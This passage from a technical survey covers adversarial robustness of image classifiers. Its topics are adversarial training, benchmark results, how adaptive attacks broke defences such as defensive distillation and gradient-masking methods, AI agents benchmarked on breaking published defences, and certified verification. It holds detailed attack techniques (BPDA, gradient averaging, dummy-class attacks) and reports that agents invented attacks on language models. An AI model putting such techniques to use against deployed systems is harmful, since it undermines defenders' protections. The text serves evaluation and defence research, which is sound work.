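Training with a strong attack has a slower problem, called robust overfitting. After a certain point, accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but falls on new ones. In 2020 Rice, Wong and Kolter showed that stopping training early avoids much of this drop, and that doing so could match the gains from many of the more elaborate methods. The results on *RobustBench*, a leaderboard run by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, are consistent with that. Rice, Wong and Kolter's network, trained with ordinary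 PGD, has a robust accuracy of 53.42%, about the same as the 53.08% of the original TRADES network, which is half as wide.

More data addresses the cause more directly, since CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Diffusion models can generate millions more. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used 300 million generated images for their best model, mixed with real ones at a ratio of seven to one. A network they trained on generated images alone reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack.

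### Progress on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table shows how the best results on CIFAR-10 have changed at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The 2017 figure is the accuracy against 20-step PGD, and the others are the robust accuracies listed on RobustBench.

| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Training on PGD examples (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.3% | 45.8% |
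| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network and extra images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Generated images | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | Better diffusion models to generate them | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | Better balance of network size and data (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by 28 points in seven years with little change to the basic method. Bartoldson and colleagues still used ten-step PGD and the TRADES loss. Most of the later gains came from larger networks and more or better data.

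Their model is still at the top of RobustBench's collection. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) instead ranks a MeanSparse model first, with 75.28%. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the activations of an already trained network. Bunzel's ranking uses only AutoAttack, whereas Croce and colleagues also accept results from attacks designed for a particular model, and they list the same MeanSparse model at 73.10%. As of July 2026, Bunzel found no model on the leaderboard newer than 2024.

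Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how much further scale could take the method. They trained networks of many sizes on datasets of different sizes and quality, and fitted the loss under attack to a formula. For perfect generated images it reduces to

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and the other symbols are constants found from the data. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E remains. The fit predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. This is a long extrapolation, since their best model used a little over 10²¹ operations, and a better training method could change the curve.

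Some of the remaining error may be due to the benchmark. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their team and GPT-4 the 2,629 altered images that their best model had misclassified. They judged 727 of them invalid, because the attack had left no recognisable object or had produced what looked like a different one. Assuming that people would correctly label every altered image the model got right, average human accuracy on the full set would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. Without the invalid images, the model's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. There were very few judges, but the result suggests that a budget of 8/255 is sometimes large enough to change what a 32 × 32 picture shows.

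On ImageNet, researchers normally use a smaller budget of 4/255. The best model in RobustBench's collection has 78.62% clean and 59.68% robust accuracy, up from 29.22% robust for a 2019 entry. An ordinarily trained network has 76.52% clean and 0.00% robust accuracy. The collection does not contain every model, and in 2024 a far larger network trained on web-scale data beat the previous ℓ∞ record by 11.4 points.

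Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that small changes to the architecture also made models significantly more robust, most notably replacing the layer that cuts an image into patches with a few convolutional layers.

### What adversarial training costs

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary step. Larger networks and datasets increase the total computation further. But the trained network is no slower to run than an ordinary one of the same size.

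The loss of clean accuracy is harder to measure, because papers on robust models seldom report how the same network performs after ordinary training. Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture. The average gap was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels to CIFAR-10's ten. About half the comparisons used a similar architecture, but all those on ImageNet used an identical one.

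*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) offers a more controlled comparison because it trained the same three ImageNet networks with and without adversarial examples. With ordinary training, they classified 80% to 83% of clean images correctly. The adversarially trained versions on RobustBench classify 72% to 74% correctly, so adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by about a tenth.

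Robustness also transfers poorly to some changes outside the training budget. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with a budget of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attack exceeded that limit. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on images with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while the three trained against ℓ∞ attacks classified 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case, because adversarial training helps on average across common kinds of image corruption. But a developer can't assume that a network trained to resist small pixel changes will handle any other particular change better. Singh and colleagues' architectural changes improved robustness to unfamiliar attacks even more than to the ℓ∞ attacks used in training.

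Adversarial training may also reduce privacy. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) studied attacks that reconstruct the faces used to train a recognition network. They reversed adversarial training so that a network relied on patterns that small changes can destroy and people cannot interpret. The share of reconstructions that another network could identify fell from 84% to 6.5%. This is only indirect evidence that making networks more robust exposes their training data, because the experiment made them less robust and more private.

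### Why the method has lasted

Many detectors and purifiers failed once attackers designed attacks around them. Adversarial training gives attackers less to design around because it changes only the network's weights, adding no separate detector to evade or random noise to average out. If training has not collapsed into gradient masking, the gradients remain useful to an attacker, and a standard white-box attack is close to the best known adaptive attack. The developer's own tests are therefore more likely to be realistic.

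Later attacks have lowered the reported robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks much less than that of DiffPure, which lost more than 27 points. Rice, Wong and Kolter reported about 58% robust accuracy for their network, and AutoAttack reduced it to 53.42%. Bartoldson and colleagues note that accuracy under AutoAttack tends to be only about one point lower than under their 40-step PGD.

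Croce and colleagues generally require defences on RobustBench to have non-zero gradients, use no randomness and run no optimisation while making a prediction, because defences that break these rules often make attacks harder to run without making the model more robust. The rules make the scores more trustworthy, but they also exclude randomised purifiers such as DiffPure. Adversarial training therefore dominates the leaderboard partly because of these rules.

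Years of failed attempts to break these networks are good evidence that known methods find most of their adversarial examples. A better method could still exist, and PGD is known to miss some adversarial examples, as it did on the small MNIST networks. Known attacks are also sufficient for many purposes. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench misclassifies 26% of test images under attack, so an attacker who tries ten random images has about a 95% chance of fooling it at least once.

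## How heuristic defences are tested and broken

Few other heuristic defences have held up as well as adversarial training. From 2016 onwards, outside researchers re-tested many heuristic defences and found that most gave much less protection than their papers reported, and often none.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation was one of the first defences with a large reported gain. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) found in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* that it cut an attack's success rate on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%.

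The method changes the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which turns its scores z into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a constant T, called the temperature, makes the probabilities less extreme:

probability of label i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Distillation uses it as follows:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Record the probabilities that it gives each training image. A digit might get 80% for "7" and 20% for "1".
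3. Train a second network on these probabilities instead of the plain labels, again at T = 100.
4. Use the second network at T = 1.

The change of temperature in step 4 stopped the attacks, rather than the softer labels, which were meant to give a smoother network with fewer blind spots. A network that has its scores divided by 100 during training learns to produce scores about 100 times larger. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of a network's scores on MNIST added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and to 482 with it.

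Suppose an ordinary network with two labels scores the correct label 5 points above the wrong one. The wrong label's probability is then about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, and the gradient of the loss is proportional to that probability. After distillation, the gap is about 500 points and the probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the gradient is also zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

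Distilled networks still have adversarial examples. Dividing all the scores by 100 restores a usable gradient without changing which label scores highest, so any image that fools the rescaled network also fools the original. When Carlini and Wagner rescaled the scores and made two smaller changes to the attack, its success rate rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, with an average of 36 pixels changed per digit. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. The comparison is not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, but it shows no sign that distillation added protection.

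Papernot and colleagues had reported that distillation shrank the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰, and they gave this as the explanation for the defence's success. In July 2016, the month of Carlini and Wagner's attack, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) added that the defence also withstood Goodfellow and colleagues' single-step attack. That attack also needs a usable gradient, so its failure was weak evidence for the defence.

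A month later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presented three stronger attacks, each using a different measure of the size of a change to an image. All three found adversarial examples for every image tested on distilled networks. The paper also proposed a test that needs no gradient from the defended network. The evaluator makes adversarial examples that an ordinary network misclassifies with high confidence, then shows them to the defended one. Distillation failed this test too. The inventors of distillation acknowledged in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers could evade it, and proposed a variant.

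### Nine defences from one conference

Researchers then began to test new defences against stronger, many-step attacks, and some defences appeared to withstand them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined all nine papers that claimed white-box robustness without a proof and were accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on "obfuscated gradients", the paper's name for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the threat model each paper had set.

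Some of these defences contained a step with no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that at ten levels 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues devised BPDA for such cases. To attack thermometer encoding, they computed the gradient as if each digit rose smoothly from zero to one.

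Against defences that used randomness, the attackers averaged the gradient over many runs. The remaining defences put the input through such a long computation that the gradient vanished or exploded during backpropagation.

The table compares the accuracy in the original papers with the accuracy under the new attacks, for the cases where both figures are available.

| Defence | Dataset | Original accuracy under attack | Under the new attack |
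|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, such as rebuilding the picture from clean patches | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend, a purifier | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Masking can also reduce the benefit of adversarial training. In the same study, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which has no thermometer encoding, kept 47% accuracy, compared with 30% for the network that combined adversarial training with the encoding. The encoding weakened the attack used in training, so the network never learned to resist a strong one.

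The inventors of random resizing considered an attack that covered many more random patterns, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Averaging gradients over those patterns later made the attack practical.

An evaluator can often detect gradient masking before designing a new attack, because masking can make weaker attacks outperform stronger ones. An attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't, and many small steps should beat one large step. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient search missed. A larger perturbation budget should help the attacker, and an unlimited one should bring success on every image, since the attacker could then replace the whole picture. Thermometer encoding failed the first check in its own paper. Adversarial examples made on a different network cut its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box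 attack left it at 80%.

The two defences that did not rely on masking were both forms of adversarial training.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

Researchers could guard against publishing weak defences by attacking them adaptively first. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they chose from three leading conferences, although almost all had come with adaptive tests. Most of the defences added no robustness. The inventors of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

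The original tests often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new defence. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the papers they examined.

k-Winners-Take-All, one of the thirteen defences, is designed to mask gradients. In each layer it keeps only the largest activations, a tenth of them in the version tested, and sets the rest to zero. A minute change to the image alters which activations survive, so the loss jumps up and down and the gradient is valid only in a tiny region around the current point. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a reported accuracy of 50.0% on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40, but the loss kept fluctuating. They then averaged the slope over 20,000 random points around the image at every step, which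 smoothed out the jumps, and the attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

Another defence had usable gradients, but the tests in its paper missed its weakness because the attacks had the wrong goal. *The Odds are Odd* describes a detector that adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the classifier's scores shift suspiciously. PGD pushes an image far into the wrong label's region, which makes the classifier abnormally confident. Attacks that look for the smallest change stop just past the boundary, where a little noise flips the label back. The detector could detect both patterns, and the paper reported a detection rate of 71.4%.

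Tramèr and colleagues picked a clean image with a different label and searched for a change to the image under attack that would give it the same classifier scores. By the detector's measure, the result was as ordinary as the clean image. Once they also averaged over the noise, the attack fooled the classifier and evaded the detector every time.

No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because an attacker has to work out how each defence functions and choose a goal that suits it.

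### Evaluation advice and AutoAttack

Carlini and colleagues had turned such experience into a checklist in 2019, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Several items test whether the attack works. For example, doubling the number of steps should not improve it, and it should succeed easily once the defence is removed. The checklist also recommends trying at least one attack that uses no gradients. If that attack succeeds more often than the gradient-based ones, the defence is probably masking its gradients. This check can fail, because randomised models often defeat gradient-free attacks too.

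Another recommendation concerns the way in which several attacks are combined. An image should count as robust only if it survives all of them:

robust accuracy = average over images of [1 if the model is correct under every attack, otherwise 0].

Suppose one attack fools a model on half the images and a second attack fools it on the other half. Reporting either attack alone gives 50% accuracy, but the correct figure is 0%, because every image has an attack that fools the model.

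Carlini and colleagues also urge researchers to release their code and trained models. Athalye's team had spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues warn that the items on their checklist are "neither necessary nor sufficient". A worthless defence could meet them all, and Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training did not meet every item even though it was one of the strongest defences then known. Where a proof of robustness is possible, Carlini and colleagues prefer it to any set of attacks.

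In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein automated part of this work with AutoAttack. It runs a fixed set of different attacks with no settings to tune, including versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and a gradient-free search. This makes results comparable across papers and prevents researchers from making a defence look stronger by choosing poor attack settings. But the definition of a successful attack is also fixed, and it may not suit a given defence.

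Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*. A dummy-class defence gives a ten-label classifier twenty outputs by adding a dummy label for each real one. The developer trains the network to assign adversarial examples to the dummy label paired with their correct label. In use, the system converts "dummy frog" to "frog".

AutoAttack tries to push the correct label's score z_y below some other score. The easiest way to do that is to raise the dummy partner's score, and the system then still gives the right answer. To cause a real error, the attacker has to bring both scores below that of a third label:

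max(z_y, z_dummy) < the highest of the other scores.

Yu and colleagues designed an attack for this goal. It reduced the leading defence of this kind to 32.01% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 100 steps, and to 29.52% in a 1,000-step version. AutoAttack had left the same defence with 58.61% after 4,900 steps. Ordinary adversarial training reaches about 50% under strong attacks. The defence's apparent gain in robustness came from the way AutoAttack measures it, although the dummy classes had seemed to improve robustness and clean accuracy together.

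Researchers still make older mistakes when testing defences. In 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, which combines predictions from several layers of a network and several resolutions of the image. Later that year, other researchers traced most of its apparent robustness to gradient masking. Carlini broke Sabre, a defence presented at a major security conference in 2024, by fixing a programming error in one line of code. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that research on language models has the same weakness, with defences usually tested only against fixed lists of attacks or weak search methods.

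### Attacks by AI agents

An AI agent that can read a defence's code and revise its own attack might adapt in a way that a fixed program cannot. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to measure this. They automatically filtered 612,495 research papers published over ten years down to 1,652 that might describe defences, then narrowed these by hand to 211 clearly different defences with public code. Most of that code still would not run after a few hours of work, often because it depended on outdated software. The final set contains 51 implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 simplified defences from an online course on the subject.

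For each defence, the agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within a standard ℓ∞ budget. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy. In the final version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that a combination of their best agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the course exercises. The table shows the results for the combination and two single models.

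| Attacker | Real defences broken | Course exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

The other 63% of the real defences are not necessarily robust, because many of the attacks failed on ordinary software problems. In the benchmark's first version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form, obtained gradients for 22, and successfully attacked 11. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, mostly because the models kept calling functions that version lacks.

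Even a perfect attacker might not score 100% on the benchmark. Mądry and colleagues' network, for example, keeps slightly more than half of its clean accuracy under PGD, so it would count as unbroken. A successful attack also does not prove that the original defence is broken, because the tested version may be simplified or poorly tuned.

These scores are from 2025 and probably understate what current agents could do, because agents have since become much better at software work. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents also invented attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The 2020 conclusion that nobody can automate adaptive attacks still holds for fixed programs like AutoAttack, but no longer for agents in general.

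Experts published a break of defensive distillation eight months after the defence appeared. In the benchmark's first version, an agent's attempt to break a defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74. At that price, anyone could test a new defence on the day its code appears, and a false claim might last only days. Researchers can run the same agents before they publish, which should remove the weakest claims. But attackers can use them too, and a company may need far longer to replace a defence than an agent needs to break it.

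### Judging a new, unbroken defence

Seven of nine defences failed in the ICLR study, and all thirteen failed in the 2020 study. Carlini and Wagner had earlier evaded or discredited all ten detectors they examined. These figures do not translate directly into a failure rate for new defences, because researchers tend to attack defences that look breakable and rarely publish attacks that fail.

The ICLR study largely avoids this problem because it covered every paper at the conference that met its criteria. Tramèr and colleagues chose their list of defences before attacking any of them and reported every result, so they did not hide any failures. However, they took only one defence for each idea, which left out most variants of adversarial training, the defences most likely to hold up. Their record of breaking thirteen out of thirteen is therefore a reasonable guide to defences that rest on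 a new mechanism, but too pessimistic for heuristic defences as a whole.

Many defences also remain unbroken simply because nobody has seriously attacked them, which makes some look better than they are. Carlini, Rando and colleagues could run only 46 of the 211 defences whose code was public, and many other papers had released no code. They add that academics seldom regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so experts have little reason to try.

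Even a broken defence may have some value. Defense-GAN, the ICLR defence that Athalye and colleagues broke only partly, still classified 55% of MNIST digits correctly under their attack.

A rough calculation shows how much an independent attack adds. If the nine ICLR defences are typical and the two that held up are robust, a new defence has a 22% chance of being as robust as its paper reports. Passing its inventors' own tests hardly changes that chance, because all nine defences had passed theirs. If outside experts attacked all nine and could expose 90% of the false claims, on average 0.7 of the seven false claims would survive along with the two true ones, so a surviving defence would have a 2/2.7, or 74%, chance of being robust. If the experts exposed only half, the chance would be 36%. Nobody can measure the true detection rate by attacks alone, because that would require knowing which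 of the surviving defences are robust.

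## Proving robustness by bounding a network's outputs

A proof of robustness covers every permitted input, unlike a series of attacks. The most direct way to get one is to calculate how much the network's scores can change while the input stays within the perturbation budget. The correct label's margin over another label is its score minus the other label's score. If the smallest possible margin over each other label is above zero, no permitted change can alter the prediction.

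Finding the smallest margin exactly is slow, so many verifiers compute a lower bound on it instead. A positive bound is a certificate of robustness, but a negative bound is inconclusive.

A network with two inputs is enough to compare the main methods. It uses the function ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Most of the networks that researchers verify consist of layers of weighted sums, each followed by a ReLU. In the example,

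p = x₁ − x₂, q = x₁ + x₂ − 0.7, y = ReLU(p) − ReLU(q) − 0.05,

where y is the margin of "frog" over the only other label, "toad". At the clean input, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, the margin is 0.25. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the attacker can choose any x₁ from 0.4 to 0.6 and any x₂ from 0.1 to 0.3. The task is to prove that y stays positive.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) works out a range for every number in the network, one layer at a time:

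1. p is smallest at 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and largest at 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.
2. q lies between 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.2 and 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.7 = 0.2.
3. ReLU(p) therefore lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and ReLU(q) between 0 and 0.2.
4. The margin y is at least 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.05 = −0.15.

The bound is negative, so it doesn't prove robustness. It is too pessimistic because it combines the smallest p, which requires x₁ = 0.4, with the largest q, which requires x₁ = 0.6. Intervals give the range of each number but lose the fact that two numbers depend on the same input. In a deep network, these errors build up from layer to layer.

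Interval bound propagation is fast, taking about as much computation as running the network twice. For each weighted sum, it computes the lower bound from the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative one, and does the reverse for the upper bound. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes it as the incomplete verifier that requires the least computation.

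### Linear relaxation

A tighter method bounds each ReLU with straight lines, which preserve its dependence on the inputs. Suppose the input t of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is positive, the ReLU leaves t unchanged, and if u is negative, it always outputs zero. Only an unstable ReLU, whose range includes both negative and positive numbers, needs an approximation. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, replaced the output z of each unstable ReLU with three conditions:

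z ≥ 0, z ≥ t, z ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l).

On a graph, these conditions enclose a triangle that contains the bent line of the ReLU and some points that no real input can produce. The extra points loosen the bound, but it remains valid. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a relaxation may add impossible activations but must never exclude a real one.

In the example, p is always positive, so ReLU(p) is simply x₁ − x₂. The range of q is −0.2 to 0.2, so ReLU(q) is at most 0.5q + 0.1. Substituting both gives

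y ≥ (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5(x₁ + x₂ − 0.7) − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.2.

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.3, where it equals −0.05. This improves on −0.15 because x₁ now has the same value everywhere it appears, but the bound is still negative, so it doesn't prove robustness. At that corner q is zero, so ReLU(q) is also zero, but the line allows it to be 0.1. Without that error, the bound would be 0.05.

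Wong and Kolter applied the relaxation to whole networks. They used the name "adversarial polytope" for the set of all final scores that the attacker can reach. Its shape is irregular and hard to search, so they enclosed it in a larger convex shape, the convex outer polytope. Finding the smallest margin in the larger shape is a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. But this program has about as many variables as the network has activations, and each image needs one program for every wrong label.

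Wong and Kolter avoided solving these linear programs by using duality. Each program has a companion problem, the dual, and any permitted solution to the dual, even one that isn't optimal, gives a valid lower bound. They showed that the dual has almost the same structure as the backward pass that computes gradients, so one slightly modified backward pass gives a bound. Applying the same procedure one layer at a time gives the l and u of each ReLU.

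CROWN, another method from 2018, repeats the substitution used in the example. It starts from the margin and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with a line that keeps the bound valid, until only the inputs remain. A ReLU that is subtracted needs a line above it, and the triangle has only one. For a ReLU that is added, any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 works, because it lies below the ReLU. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes α-CROWN, which adjusts this slope by gradient ascent to raise the bound. α-CROWN cannot help in the example, because the only unstable ReLU there is subtracted.

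### Exact verification

The remaining error comes from approximating ReLU(q), and considering two cases removes it:

- If q ≤ 0, then ReLU(q) = 0 and y = x₁ − x₂ − 0.05, which is at least 0.05.
- If q ≥ 0, then ReLU(q) = q and y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 0.7) − 0.05 = 0.65 − 2x₂, which is also at least 0.05.

Every permitted input falls under one of the cases, so y is always positive and the prediction is certified. The bound is exact because y equals 0.05 at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.3.

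Branch and bound automates this reasoning. The verifier computes a bound, and if the bound is inconclusive, it splits an unstable ReLU into its two cases and computes a bound for each. It drops the cases it has proved and splits the others again. The search ends when no cases remain or when a case yields a real adversarial example. The method is complete because the network is linear once every ReLU has a fixed state, and a linear program can then find the exact minimum. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes how verifiers also tighten the bounds after each split, which often settles a case without further splitting.

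A verifier can split the input region instead, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains. Cutting the range of x₁ into five equal strips would prove the example with intervals alone, since the lower bound in every strip is at least 0.01. Splitting works well for networks with few inputs, but halving the range of every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image once would create 2³⁰⁷² regions.

Mixed-integer programming expresses the two cases with a variable d that must be 0 or 1. For the output z of ReLU(q), the constraints are

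z ≥ 0, z ≥ q, z ≤ 0.2d, z ≤ q + 0.2(1 − d).

Setting d = 0 makes z zero, and setting d = 1 makes z equal q. A general-purpose solver first lets d take any value between 0 and 1. Adding the last two constraints then gives 2z ≤ q + 0.2, which is the upper line of the triangle. So the solver starts from the linear relaxation and reaches the exact answer by fixing such variables at 0 or 1, one after another. Tjeng and colleagues used this method to compute true robust accuracy for small MNIST networks.

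Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combine logic with arithmetic, look for a counterexample instead. They add the condition y ≤ 0 to the network's equations and search for inputs that satisfy them all. In the example, both cases for q contradict y ≤ 0, so no counterexample exists. Modern solvers also reuse such contradictions. NeuralSAT, a VNN-COMP tool, records combinations of ReLU states that it has ruled out and skips every later case that contains them.

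### Why exact verification is NP-hard

A network with n unstable ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 10³⁰¹ when n is 1,000. Good bounds rule out most cases early, but there is strong reason to think no method can do this quickly for every network.

This is because ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles such as 3-SAT. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause might be "A or B or not C". 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have none known after decades of work. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

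A benchmark in VNN-COMP, designed by Edoardo Manino, translates 3-SAT formulas into networks with one hidden layer. The translation can work as follows:

1. Represent each variable by an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. Add one ReLU per clause. The clause above fails only if A = 0, B = 0 and C = 1, and ReLU(C − A − B) is 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven.
3. Let the first output be 1 minus the sum of these ReLUs. For true-or-false inputs, it reaches 1 only if every clause holds.
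4. Add two ReLUs per variable to compute ReLU(A) − ReLU(2A − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The second output is the sum of these terms, so it is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1.

The formula has a solution exactly when some input brings the network's first output to 1 while the second stays at zero. For a formula with v variables and c clauses, the network needs only c + 2v ReLUs, so it can be built quickly. A verifier that could quickly check any ReLU network for such an input would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, so exact verification is NP-hard.

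This describes the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier. Four tools in the 2026 competition solved all 100 of Manino's puzzles, which had up to 100 variables.

### Certified training

Networks trained in the usual ways are hard to verify even when they resist attack. De Palma adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network for a budget of 2/255, and it kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack. A branch-and-bound verifier with up to ten minutes per image could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. The true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere between those figures.

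Certified training makes a network easier to verify by minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The developer replaces each margin in the loss with its lower bound, then trains by gradient descent as usual.

In the two-input example, the standard loss is log(1 + e⁻ʸ). The true worst case, y = 0.05, gives a loss of 0.668. The linear relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.718 on this loss, and intervals give an upper bound of 0.771. Training on either bound pushes the weights towards values for which the verifier can prove a larger margin.

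Wong and Kolter trained a convolutional MNIST network this way and proved that no attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 could raise its test error above 5.8%. Tjeng and colleagues later examined an MNIST network with the same certified error and found that its exact worst-case error was 4.4%, so the relaxation had overstated the error only slightly. At about the same time as Wong and Kolter, Raghunathan and colleagues used a semidefinite relaxation, which captures some interactions between neurons that are lost when each neuron has its own triangle. Their method applied only to fully connected networks with two layers and guaranteed an error of at most 35% on MNIST. Much of the difference probably comes from the network design. When Wong and Kolter used the same small networks, they got a lower certified error than Raghunathan and colleagues but a higher clean error.

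A system can also use certificates to detect attacks, much like the slow detector in Tramèr's proof. If it rejects every uncertified input, it catches every label-changing attack within the budget, but it also rejects any clean image that the verifier cannot certify.

### Looser bounds train better networks

Intervals give the loosest bounds but have worked best in training. For perturbations of up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10, interval training reaches about 56% certified accuracy in results collected by De Palma, compared with 54% for a method that adds CROWN's tighter bounds. The usual explanation is that tighter relaxations make the loss less smooth and harder to minimise. Interval training also changes the network so that intervals become fairly accurate for it, which matters more than how accurate they are for an ordinary network.

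The cost is clean accuracy. Interval training classifies only about 68% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly at 2/255 and 49% at 8/255, because keeping every interval narrow limits what the network can learn. Newer methods therefore mix the two kinds of training. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

(1 − α) · loss on an adversarial example + α · interval loss,

where α lies between 0 and 1. A related method, CC-IBP, mixes the margins instead of the losses. In the two-input example, the lowest margin an attack can find is 0.05 and the interval bound is −0.15. With α = 0.01, CC-IBP trains on a margin of 0.048, and with α = 0.5 on one of −0.05. De Palma used these two values of α for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255, so at the smaller budget only 1% of the mixture comes from the interval bound. SABR, a third method, computes intervals over a small box around an adversarial example instead of over the whole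 budget.

These mixed losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. Instead, a branch-and-bound verifier checks the trained network and produces the certificates.

### Distillation and current certified accuracies

Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, an adversarially trained network that the certified network, or student, learns to imitate. Defensive distillation uses the same basic technique, but here a verifier checks the result. De Palma's CC-Dist adds a term to the CC-IBP loss that pulls the student's activations just before the last layer towards the teacher's on the clean image. AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trains the student so that its label probabilities on an adversarial example match the teacher's on the clean image, and adds the interval loss.

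The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. The last row gives results for the networks Konstantin Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP for VNN-COMP 2026, using whichever of two network widths had the better certified accuracy. TinyImageNet has 200 labels and 64 × 64 images.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
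| MTL-IBP, earlier results | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
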